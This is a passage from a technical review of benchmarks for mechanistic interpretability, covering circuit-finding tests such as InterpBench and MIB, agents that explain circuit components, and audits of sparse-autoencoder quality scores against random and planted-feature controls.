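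loss = error on ordinary inputs + error after swaps in assigned components + w × error after swaps in spare components

where w lies between 0.4 and 10, depending on the task. They trained until the network passed every swap on a separate set of inputs. The collection has 86 networks, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit.

Without the strictness penalty, some components outside the circuit substantially affected the output. The penalty removed almost all of this effect, whether the researchers tested for it by swapping activations or by replacing them with averages. Setting activations to zero still revealed effects outside the circuit, so Gupta and colleagues admit that the circuits may not be entirely true, though they note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. Whether the known circuits appear correct thus depends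 on the choice of ablation, as the faithfulness scores in GPT-2 small did.

The evidence for realism is indirect. In one layer, the weights of a strictly trained network were distributed much like those of an ordinary trained network, and quite unlike those of a compiled one. A standard search for circuits also affected strictly trained and ordinary networks in more similar ways. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) accepts that the weights are distributed like those of trained networks, but calls the greater realism "claimed".

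Gupta and colleagues then used 16 of the networks to compare five methods of finding circuits, scoring each by how well it ranked the circuit's real connections above the others. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, beat subnetwork probing, which learns which components it can switch off (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison on circuits that people had found by hand showed no significant difference between the two. Known answers are an advantage because errors in a hypothesized circuit can hide differences between the methods scored against it.

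The networks are very small, and each carries out a single algorithm. Gupta and colleagues reply that a method that can't find the right circuit in these networks won't give faithful results in a state-of-the-art language model. This makes failure more informative than success, but a failure can also mislead. The gradients in the networks were very small, possibly because the researchers had trained the networks to perfection, and they say this could explain why subnetwork probing and another method that uses gradients did badly. If so, the methods failed because of how the test was built, and might do better on a language model.

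### Explaining a component after finding it

A method can identify the MLP layer and attention head that form the letter-counting network's circuit without explaining that the layer marks each "x" and the head averages the marks. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested whether language models could supply this kind of explanation. They labelled all 163 components in the circuits of 84 InterpBench networks, using the source programs to determine what each component does. They left out the indirect-object task because a language model might remember the published answer.

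The language model works as an agent that can write and run its own code. For each component, it observes the activations, proposes what the component does, and tests the proposal by intervening. If the proposal fails the test, the agent can try again, with up to three attempts in all. It then chooses one of five labels for the component and describes in words the component's role and the task the whole network performs. Two language models grade the written answers, and the lower grade counts. On a sample, their grades agreed well with those of human judges.

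The last column of the table comes from a separate test on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, a language model not built to follow a known circuit.

| Agent's language model | Right label | Description quality (0 to 1) | Right task | Code that ran | Right roles in Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% | 1 of 10 |
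| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% | 6 of 10 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% | Not tested |

The label scores are less impressive than they look. An agent that called every component a "mapper", the most common label, would be right 44 per cent of the time (72 of 163). Qwen3-Coder chose the right label for two-thirds of the components but described them poorly, so an agent can choose the right coarse label without understanding the component well.

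Most of the problems arose after the agents had formed a hypothesis. On a sample of 17 components, the three stronger models' hypotheses almost always followed from their observations. But some of their planned experiments tested only part of the hypothesis, and others never ran because of coding errors. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but almost half of its code failed.

Naming the network's task may not require looking inside it. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the networks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without imposing their three-step procedure. It named the right task as often as their own agent did when both used the same language model. But it carried out a causal intervention in only 15 cases, and in 4 cases it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network. A correct answer obtained this way doesn't help a scientist who wants to know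 how the network works.

The benchmark ranking changed the first time it was tested on a trained model, Llama-3-8B, which is evidence against relying on built networks alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the best descriptions on the benchmark but by far the worst on Llama-3-8B, where it often mistook signals that merely accompanied the answer for causes of it. However, one circuit with ten components can't establish a general pattern, and the researchers had to work out the components' correct roles themselves.

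### A benchmark for trained language models

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses ordinary trained models, whose mechanisms nobody knows for certain, but it standardises how methods are tested. Everyone uses the same prompts and the same replacement prompts for the ablations, which removes much of the freedom that made earlier faithfulness scores hard to compare. Public leaderboards rank the methods, and the final scores come from test prompts that entrants can't see.

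The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. They complete indirect-object sentences, add and subtract numbers of up to two digits, answer multiple-choice questions whose answers appear in the prompt, and answer school science questions. Mueller and colleagues chose the last two tasks because few or no interpretability researchers had studied them, so gains on them are less likely to result from years of tuning on the same example.

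The benchmark has two tracks. In circuit localisation, a method has to find the components and connections that matter most for a task. In causal variable localisation, it has to find where a model stores an intermediate result, such as the carried digit in an addition.

#### Scoring circuits

Let m be the strength of a model's preference for the right answer over the answer that fits the replacement prompt. Mueller and colleagues define the faithfulness of a circuit C in a network N as

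f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where ∅ is the network with every component ablated. If the full network scores 4, the fully ablated network −4 and the circuit 2, then f is 6/8, or 0.75. A value of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer exactly as strongly as the full network does.

Faithfulness depends on how large a circuit is allowed to be, so each method has to supply circuits of many sizes. If k is the proportion of the network's connections that a circuit may keep, the two final scores are

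CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards finding the parts that help the model give the right answer, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) rewards matching the model's behaviour, including the parts that hurt its performance, and zero is best. The researchers measure f at a few sizes between 0.1 and 100 per cent of the connections and use these measurements to estimate the areas. Both scores favour methods that get good results from small circuits, so they combine faithfulness with a form of minimality.

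Suppose one method finds circuits with an f of 1 at every size, and another finds circuits with an f of 0.5 at sizes up to half the network and 1.5 above that. Both methods have a CPR of 1, but the first has a CMD of 0 and the second has a CMD of 0.5. CPR can also exceed 1 when the circuits favour the right answer more strongly than the model does. Such a score is useful to someone looking for the source of an ability, but it no longer measures how closely the circuits resemble the model.

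The best method overall was a form of attribution patching. Exact patching swaps the activations along one connection at a time, with a separate run of the model for each. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of all these swaps at once, and the best version averages the gradients over several steps between the two prompts, as in integrated gradients. The table gives CMD for some of the methods. The last column shows how well each method ranked the connections in a network that Mueller and colleagues had trained to follow a known indirect-object circuit. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing should average 0.5.

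| Method | GPT-2 small, indirect object | Llama-3.1, indirect object | Llama-3.1, hard science questions | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | Not run | Not run | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching with averages | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Integrated gradients, inputs (overall winner) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
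| Integrated gradients, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

The two kinds of test rank the methods differently. The best method overall did no better on the known circuit than information flow routes, which makes no interventions and did worse than random choice on Llama's indirect-object sentences. Exact patching came closest to GPT-2 small's behaviour but did worse than chance on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples for exact patching because it is slow. The comparison involves only one built network, so it can't show which test is better. But if faithfulness and recovery of the true circuit measure the same thing, the scores should agree more closely, so on this evidence the benchmark lacks convergent validity.

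The benchmark's design also favors some methods. Circuits scored highest when researchers had found them with the same kind of ablation that the benchmark uses. Mueller and colleagues expected this, since the search then closely resembles the test.

#### Sparse autoencoders against raw neurons

In the other track, researchers write down a simple procedure that the model might follow and name one of the procedure's variables, such as the carried digit in addition. For 17 + 25, the procedure carries a 1 and gives 42. If the researchers replace that 1 with the 0 carried in 30 + 47, the procedure gives 32. A method has to find the part of the model's activations that holds the carried digit, so that the same swap makes the model give 32 as well. The method's score is the percentage of swaps in which the model and the procedure agree.

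Methods differ in how they divide up the activations. Some use raw neurons, which here means the individual numbers in an activation, and others use the items in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. For both, the researchers train a mask to select the neurons or dictionary items that best match the variable. Distributed alignment search instead learns new directions in the activations for each variable. The table gives averages over the layers of Llama-3.1 8B.

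| Variable | Learned directions | Raw neurons | Sparse autoencoder | All activations together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right option, simple questions | 77 | 66 | 58 | 46 |
| Position of the right option, easier science questions | 74 | 69 | 55 | 47 |
| A city's continent | 75 | 68 | 64 | 53 |
| The carried one | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |

Mueller and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders with raw neurons on 16 combinations of model and variable. Averaged across layers, the autoencoders scored lower on all 16. Even at the best layer, they scored higher on only three, each by one point. The autoencoders, which researchers train separately at some expense, therefore gave them no better units for this task than the model's own neurons.

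The test covers only variables that somebody thought of in advance. Researchers often use sparse autoencoders to look for features that nobody has named, and the track does not measure how well they work for that purpose. Sparse autoencoders may also do well by other standards, such as how accurately they reconstruct the activations.

Low scores on the carry-the-one variable are harder to interpret. The method may have missed the variable, or the models may add numbers without carrying anything. No method did better than chance on Gemma-2, and Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the variable may not exist. The track therefore tests a method and a guess about the model together, just as Duhem said experiments test several hypotheses at once. A built network doesn't have this problem because its makers know which variables it contains.

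### Whether the results show real progress

Mueller and colleagues conclude from these results that there has been "real progress in mechanistic interpretability", citing clear differences between methods. But these differences show only that some methods are better than others. The field has advanced only if the better methods are also newer.

For circuits, this is partly true. Researchers proposed basic attribution patching in 2023 and the winning version in 2024. On indirect-object sentences in Qwen-2.5, the change reduced the circuit's distance from the model's behaviour from 0.15 to 0.02. This substantial gain doesn't come from a difference in ablation, because Mueller and colleagues tested both methods in the same way. But two of them had also helped develop the winning version, so the test was not fully independent. For causal variables, the record is mixed. Distributed alignment search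 did better than older ways of dividing up the activations, but sparse autoencoders did not, although many researchers had worked on them in the meantime. The results therefore support a claim about particular methods more than one about mechanistic interpretability as a whole.

The claim also depends on what the benchmark measures. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge this, describing any benchmark as a claim about what should matter to a field. They say the key goal of at least part of mechanistic interpretability is to be able to locate mechanisms and test them causally. Many researchers would agree, but this is still a choice. A method can get a perfect score in the circuit track by returning an unlabelled list of connections, even if nobody knows what the connections do. Khan and colleagues tried to fill this gap.

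At the invented bank, the scientist would welcome a better way to find the circuit for employment gaps, since she can't study a mechanism before she has located it. The engineer would still need to know whether she could remove the penalty more effectively than by adding a sentence of instructions. The regulator would want to know what the circuit leaves out on unusual applications, which an average over standard prompts could hide. All three could accept the benchmark as a measure of progress if better localisation reliably led to better control and auditing, but the benchmark's scores can't show whether it does.

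### What new entrants gained on a fixed ruler

Later in 2025, the organisers of BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing language models, used MIB for an open competition. Four teams entered ten methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) compares them with the methods that Mueller and colleagues had already tested.

| Test | Best earlier score | Best entry |
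|---|---|---|
| CPR, indirect object, GPT-2 small | 2.30 | 2.43 |
| CPR, indirect object, Qwen-2.5 | 1.63 | 1.88 |
| CPR, indirect object, Llama-3.1 | 2.08 | 2.39 |
| CPR, indirect object, Gemma-2 | 3.20 | 3.01 |
| CPR, simple questions, Llama-3.1 | 1.87 | 1.22 |
| Finding a city's continent, Llama-3.1 | 75 | 84 |
| Finding a city's country, Llama-3.1 | 58 | 70 |
| Finding the carried one, Llama-3.1 | 54 | 53 |

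One team improved its circuits by averaging the importance scores from several methods. Another noticed that a connection could seem helpful in one sample of prompts and harmful in another, and discarded connections whose effects kept changing sign. Different entries won on different tests, and Arad and colleagues found no clear winner. Many cells in their tables are empty. For example, the team with the highest CPR on GPT-2 small reported that score for only 3 of the 11 combinations of model and task.

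The competition shows how useful a shared benchmark can be. People can recognise the rise from 75 to 84 without agreeing on the purpose of interpretability, and the teams couldn't have achieved it by choosing an easier test. But a higher score still needs interpretation. A CPR of 2.43 means that, averaged over sizes, the circuits favour the right answer more than twice as strongly as GPT-2 small does, so the rise from 2.30 took them further from the model's own behaviour. The same method also achieved a CMD of 0.03, but circuits with a CPR of 2.43 must have a CMD of at least 1.43. The two scores must therefore belong to different selections of connections. They measure how well the method does two separate jobs, and no single circuit does both well.

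The gains on causal variables raise a more serious doubt. One team added non-linear steps to distributed alignment search so that it could combine activations in more complicated ways. Arad and colleagues warn that very flexible methods can find almost any variable, including one that the model doesn't have. The method may have learned to work out a city's country itself instead of finding where Llama stores it. The team's simpler variant scored about as well as the more flexible one, which is mildly reassuring, but a null control would be a stronger check. If the method also scored 70 on a network with random weights, the 12-point improvement would be weak evidence about Llama. Arad and colleagues call for more controls before anyone accepts the variables as real.

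### Guidelines that anyone could revise

Even with a shared benchmark, researchers can reach opposite conclusions about the same network. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that contradicted each other on how networks learn group operations, a generalised form of arithmetic. A third paper later showed that each was partly right, but that their methods had made the results impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues therefore want researchers to agree on how to run and check experiments, which doesn't require agreeing on what interpretability is for.

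They propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed experiments, criticisms and partial results at any time. Much of this material already exists, but it is scattered across forums, private messages and social media, and newcomers rarely find it. If a problem recurred, someone could propose a guideline to prevent it, and others could argue for or against the guideline with experimental evidence. Professional auditors could then use the guidelines that survived. The platform would also record which assumptions each claim depends on, so that it could warn everyone following a claim if one of its assumptions failed.

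Under their sample guidelines, which address familiar weaknesses, researchers should run a method on a random model and check that its results get worse, report failures as well as successes, follow a probe with a causal intervention, and repeat patching experiments with several sets of prompts. Other fields provide precedents, such as biologists' 2001 agreement on the minimum information to report about a microarray experiment. To encourage participation, the platform would give researchers public credit for reviews and small corrections, which currently do little for their careers.

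Lan and colleagues argue that somebody has to define what it means to steer a model well, and to show that the tests resemble the conditions in which people will use the method. If a method passed its tests but failed once deployed, the guidelines should require better tests. Some researchers might object that a steering method that works needs no further checking, but this is a good reply to anyone who relies on a few impressive examples. However, it still judges a method by its practical results in the end, which suits the engineer's aim better than the scientist's.

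Another objection is that standards will discourage new ideas. Lan and colleagues reply that the guidelines should be minimal, that each needs a reason and evidence, and that the community should remove any that seem arbitrary. They say that passing a checklist should never count as proof that a study is sound. Because anyone could propose a revision at any time, they think the field could begin now without locking in its assumptions too early. None of this has been tried, and they acknowledge that the platform would need active users it doesn't yet have.

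Some procedures should be acceptable to everyone. The scientist, the engineer and the regulator can all require a null control, for example. Other procedures, such as mean or zero ablation, have to be chosen to fit the question. An auditor can't say which ablation a study should have used until its authors say what they were trying to explain.

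## Sparse autoencoders judged by their own quality scores

Sparse autoencoders did no better than raw neurons at locating variables in the MIB benchmark, but their developers have mostly measured progress in other ways. Two groups applied the method to language models in 2023, one of them in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Researchers have since proposed many new designs, usually supported by evidence that they reconstruct a model's activations more accurately. Several teams have now tested whether better scores mean better features.

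### What the method tries to recover

The method assumes superposition, in which the directions of many features overlap, so that an activation x is a sum of a few of them:

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

Each f is the direction of a feature, and each a is that feature's strength. For any word, almost all the strengths are zero. In the invented loan model, one activation might be 3 times the direction for an employment gap plus 4 times the direction for a large loan.

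A sparse autoencoder has to work out both the directions and the strengths from the activations alone. Its encoder turns an activation into a long list of strengths z, one for each item in the dictionary. Its decoder multiplies each strength by that item's direction and adds up the results, which gives a reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts both parts to reduce

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

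The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, penalizes the total strength and so pushes most strengths to zero. Some newer designs limit the number of active items directly. TopK, for example, keeps the k strongest items for each activation and sets the rest to zero.

This formula doesn't include the true features, and a wrong dictionary can score better on it than the right one. Suppose the direction for an employment gap is (1, 0) and the direction for a large loan is (0, 1), so the activation in the example is (3, 4). A dictionary with both directions reconstructs it perfectly with strengths of 3 and 4, so the penalty is 7λ. A dictionary with the single direction (0.6, 0.8) also reconstructs it perfectly, but with a strength of 5, so the penalty is 5λ. If gaps and large loans often occur together, training will favour one item for the combination, even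 though the model stored two features.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes a related fault called feature absorption. When one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal", an autoencoder can use fewer active items by learning "pig" and "mammal except pig". An item that seems to represent mammals then fails to activate for some of them, for no obvious reason.

### Why reconstruction became the measure of improvement

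Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check a dictionary against. Reconstruction error needs neither such a list nor labelled data, and training already calculates it. An autoencoder can always reduce the error by using more items, so researchers compare designs at the same average number of active items, known as L0. They often report the error as explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction) / (mean squared distance of the activations from their average)

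The value is 0 if the reconstruction is no better than the average activation, and 1 if it is perfect.

Reconstruction at a given sparsity could be a measure of features because an autoencoder with only a few active items should make large errors if their directions are wrong. Karvonen and colleagues give the counterexample of an autoencoder with an unlimited dictionary, which could store a separate item for every activation. It would reconstruct everything perfectly with one active item at a time, but the dictionary would only repeat the activations without explaining them. They report that most work on new designs nevertheless relied on this measure.

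### The eight SAEBench scores

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to measure more of what people want from an autoencoder. It has eight scores.

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the language model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces its activations |
| Automated interpretability | How well a language model can predict where an item is active from a written description of it |
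| Sparse probing | How accurately a probe can detect a concept from one or a few items |
| Feature absorption | How often the main item for a concept fails because other items cover part of it |
| RAVEL | Whether swapping items changes one fact, such as the country Paris is in, and leaves related facts alone |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing items removes knowledge of biology and preserves other knowledge |
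| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few items stops a probe for profession from relying on gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing the items for one class harms only the probe for that class |

The team tested more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs, and different designs did best on different scores. Matryoshka autoencoders nest a small dictionary inside larger ones, and each dictionary is trained to reconstruct the activations on its own. In the language model Gemma-2-2B, these autoencoders did best on five of the eight scores at the usual levels of sparsity, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately than TopK and its variant BatchTopK.

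Enlarging the dictionary from about 4,000 items to 65,000 generally improved reconstruction and automated interpretability, but in most designs it worsened absorption and SCR. A developer could therefore call the same change progress or a step backwards. Karvonen and colleagues decline to combine the scores into one because any choice of weights would be arbitrary. The three readers of the loan model had the same difficulty ranking tools A and C.

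### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied the null control that Adebayo and colleagues had used on saliency maps to autoencoders. The researchers trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. Some copies had the weights from before training, and others had new random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones. A language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder, and the researchers tested whether it could use the descriptions to recognise where those features were active.

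In the largest model, the interpretability scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Explained variance was often similar. To check that the interpretability scores could fall at all, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector every time a word appeared, so that no word had a consistent representation. The scores then fell almost to chance.

Items from random networks tended to respond to a single word or very few words, while items from the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range, as expected if those layers represent more abstract properties. An item that responds only to the word "bank" is easy to describe, and a random network still passes on enough information about individual words for an autoencoder to find such items. High interpretability scores therefore don't show that a network learned the features being scored, although a trained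 network may well have learned some of them.

Heap and colleagues found a wider gap between the scores of trained and random networks in the smallest Pythia models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that the scores clearly separated the two in networks with one layer. But the scores overlapped most in large models, so these results are of little help to people who want to study those.

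### Recovering features that researchers planted

Researchers can also test an autoencoder on data whose features they chose themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues generated artificial activations of 100 numbers each, adding together about 20 of 3,200 known feature directions to make each one. They trained four autoencoder designs on these activations, giving each a dictionary of 3,200 items and the correct sparsity. They then measured the cosine similarity between each true feature and the closest dictionary item, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

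In the more realistic version of the test, where some features occurred much more often than others, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9 per cent. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent, while BatchTopK came close to only 3 of the 3,200. The features could therefore be found, and the other designs missed them while still reconstructing the data fairly well.

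A recovery rate of 7–9 per cent matters less to someone who cares mainly about common features. The rarest features occurred in about one activation in 300,000 and the most common in about one in 16. With the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all occurrences, and the three designs found almost only common ones. By the same calculation, the most common 43 per cent account for about 99 per cent. If TopK found mostly those, it covered far more of the data's real structure than the other designs, but its explained variance was no higher.

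In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) introduce a larger artificial test with correlated, hierarchical features. They argue that benchmarks based on language models are too noisy to distinguish between designs. Like Lindner and colleagues with compiled networks, they treat their test as a minimum bar, since its features are directions by construction. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench, and the table shows the results with 20 active items.

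| Design | Explained variance | Average similarity between true features and the closest items |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 |

This time, the designs ranked in the same order on reconstruction as on recovery. But the reconstruction scores did not show how poor the recovery was, since average similarity was 0.32 when explained variance was 0.80. Reconstruction may help researchers choose between designs, even though a high score does not guarantee that a dictionary contains the true features.

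### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with three partly random versions on real activations, where nobody knows the true features. Each dictionary item has an encoder direction, which determines when the item is active, and a decoder direction, which the item adds to the reconstruction.

- **Frozen decoder.** The decoder directions stay at random values, while the encoder learns as usual.
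- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The decoder directions start at random values and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. The encoder again learns as usual.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder directions stay at random values, while the decoder and the thresholds for activating each item learn.

If the scores reflect learned features, ordinary autoencoders should do much better than these partly random controls. In the main results, which used BatchTopK autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, the controls scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts with RAVEL. Some of the controls had features for recognisable ideas, such as expressions about future events and deadlines.

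No single control achieved all three results. The probing score came from the control with a frozen decoder, which scored only 0.55 for editing. The editing score came from the control with a soft-frozen decoder, which scored 0.66 for probing. In tests on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, ordinary autoencoders scored significantly higher than the controls in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The remaining comparisons may have missed real differences because each version had only three training runs. The controls are therefore better described as close to ordinary autoencoders than as equal to them.

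The controls also contain a lot of learning. In each of them, at least half of the autoencoder is free to learn, and the soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests. If a direction of length 1 has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point, the part of it that is perpendicular to the start has length

√(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random starting direction will almost never have a cosine similarity of 0.8 or more with a given feature. That is true, but a direction can carry information about a feature at a lower similarity. Two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02 (1/√2304). The learned part of a soft-frozen direction could raise its similarity with a feature to about 0.6, roughly 30 times as much.

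Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits. The second column below is calculated from the limit, and the bottom row comes from their frozen decoder with the same kind of random start.

| Minimum similarity to the start | Longest possible learned part | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (ordinary autoencoder) | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
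| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The probing score hardly depends on how much the decoder can learn. The editing score seems to depend on it, although the differences between the first four rows are within the variation across training runs. An edit that changed nothing should score about 0.5, because RAVEL averages success at changing the chosen fact with success at leaving the others alone. The frozen decoder was therefore not much better than no edit.

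In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested two harsher controls on a public autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B. In one, he shuffled the trained decoder so that each latent had another latent's direction. In the other, he randomized the whole autoencoder and adjusted its threshold to keep the number of active latents the same.

| Autoencoder | Probing, five items | Automated interpretability | RAVEL |
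|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Trained, with a shuffled decoder | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| Entirely random | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.29 |

Shuffling the decoder left the first two scores unchanged, because both depend only on when items are active. They can't be used to detect a bad decoder, which helps to explain why Korznikov and colleagues' decoder controls did well on them. When the encoder was random too, every score fell by much more than its usual variation. We can therefore use the scores to tell an autoencoder that has learned something from one that has learned nothing, but not to show that it has learned the right features. This is close to what Korznikov and colleagues conclude. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders rather than a judgment of the method, and recommend reporting the three controls alongside any new design.

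### How large a gain has to be

Most papers on autoencoders compare two trained versions that differ in some detail, so the scores also have to detect small improvements. Chanin, who had helped build SAEBench, audited six of its evaluations in May 2026, including a newer form of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. He first ran each evaluation five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the random seed, which determines choices such as which items to sample. Any change in the score was therefore noise.

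| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing with 113 datasets, one item | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Probing with 5 datasets, one item | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, main score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, removing 10 items | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, removing 50 items | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

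Suppose a team reports that its new design raises the accuracy of one-item probing by 0.02, having evaluated the old and new autoencoders once each. If s is the standard deviation of the score, Chanin's threshold for a reliable difference is

2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

The factor √2 accounts for variation in both scores, and 2.78 is the multiplier for 95 per cent confidence when s comes from only five runs. With 5 datasets, s is 0.009 and the threshold is 0.035, so a gain of 0.02 could easily be noise. With 113 datasets, s is 0.001 and the threshold is 0.004, so the same gain is five times the threshold. The team could also keep the 5 datasets and average five evaluations of each autoencoder, which by Chanin's formula would lower the threshold to about 0.013.

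Even a reliable difference between two autoencoders may not be due to the new design, because training either one again from a different random start might reverse the result. To measure this, Chanin trained each of four versions of a Matryoshka autoencoder three times. The versions differed in a single setting, and he calculated how much of the variation in each score came from that setting and how much from the random start or fluctuations during training.

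Only 7 of the 34 scores he examined clearly separated the four versions. Three of them (squared error, explained variance and cosine similarity) measure nearly the same thing, reconstruction. The other four were the proportion of dictionary items in use, the newer probing score with one item and with five items, and the main RAVEL score. SAEBench was meant to look beyond reconstruction, but reconstruction remained the most dependable way to tell similar autoencoders apart. On the older one-item probing score, a different version came out best in each of the three training runs.

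### Two scores that fell as training went on

A good quality score should rise during training if training improves the autoencoder. Chanin followed four autoencoders through training on 1.5 billion tokens (words or parts of words). When the evaluation removed 500 items, both SCR and TPP fell as training continued, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. With the standard setting of 10 items, TPP rose for all four autoencoders, but SCR fell for two.

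Chanin also checked the scores against ground truth by adapting the evaluations to SynthSAEBench, where he could calculate how well each of 35 autoencoders had recovered the true features. Versions of sparse probing had rank correlations with recovery of about 0.5 to 0.9 for concepts that the autoencoders had enough items to learn. TPP at its standard setting had no relationship with recovery. SCR's correlation with recovery was 0.65 at its standard setting but −0.64 when the evaluation removed 500 items. A perfect dictionary made from the true features got a lower standard SCR score than 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders.

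Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP. These were two of the five scores on which Matryoshka autoencoders had beaten other designs in SAEBench, so the claimed advantage of Matryoshka autoencoders now depends mainly on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing. Chanin did not audit absorption, which he regards as a diagnosis of one fault, not a measure of overall quality.

### Whether the scores agree

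If the scores measure a common quality, they should rank autoencoders similarly, which would be evidence of convergent validity. Chanin measured this similarity with rank correlations. For example, if one score ranks four autoencoders A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, C, A, D, the correlation is 0.4.

The average correlation between scores was 0.44 for four autoencoders that differed greatly in design or sparsity, but 0.08 for four similar Matryoshka versions. In one form of sparse probing, the rankings with one item and with ten items had a correlation of −0.4.

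Some of this disagreement may be noise. Two good scores will disagree about autoencoders of almost equal quality if random variation is larger than the differences between the autoencoders, so the figure of 0.08 doesn't prove that the scores measure different things. The figure of 0.44 may be too high, because many of the pairs compare two settings of one score, and these might agree more than independent measures would. Both averages also depend on small sets of autoencoders trained on one language model. Whatever the cause of the disagreement, most improvements that researchers propose are small changes to an existing design, and for those the choice of score can decide which version ranks higher.

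### What rising scores showed

Karvonen and colleagues found that newer sparse autoencoder designs reconstruct activations better than the original design at the same sparsity. Chanin's audit found reconstruction at a given sparsity to be a stable measure, and ordinary autoencoders always beat partly random ones on it. The newer designs are therefore progress on a fixed test, which matters to anyone who wants a compact substitute for a model's activations.

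The scientist at the bank wanted to know which features the loan model uses. For her, better reconstruction is weak evidence, since in the tests with planted features an autoencoder could explain 71 per cent of the variance and miss more than nine-tenths of the features. A high interpretability score means that a language model can describe when the items are active. The loan model still may not have learned the corresponding features, because items from random networks can score just as high. To choose between two variants of one design, she could trust a small difference in reconstruction, or in the probing score with 113 datasets, more than a similar difference in SCR or TPP. She would still need several training runs of each variant.

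The evidence for Matryoshka autoencoders is similarly mixed. They separated concepts better than other designs in Gemma-2-2B, even excluding the two discredited scores. In Pythia-160M, their advantage on SCR disappeared. On SynthSAEBench, they were the worst at recovering planted features among the four designs that Korznikov and colleagues tried.

Tests with planted features come closest to measuring what the scientist wants, but they rely on the assumptions that a network stores its features as fixed directions and that one correct list of them exists. Williams and colleagues doubt this. If they are right, a design could recover every planted feature and still give only one of several equally good descriptions of a real model.

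## Sparse autoencoders judged on practical tasks

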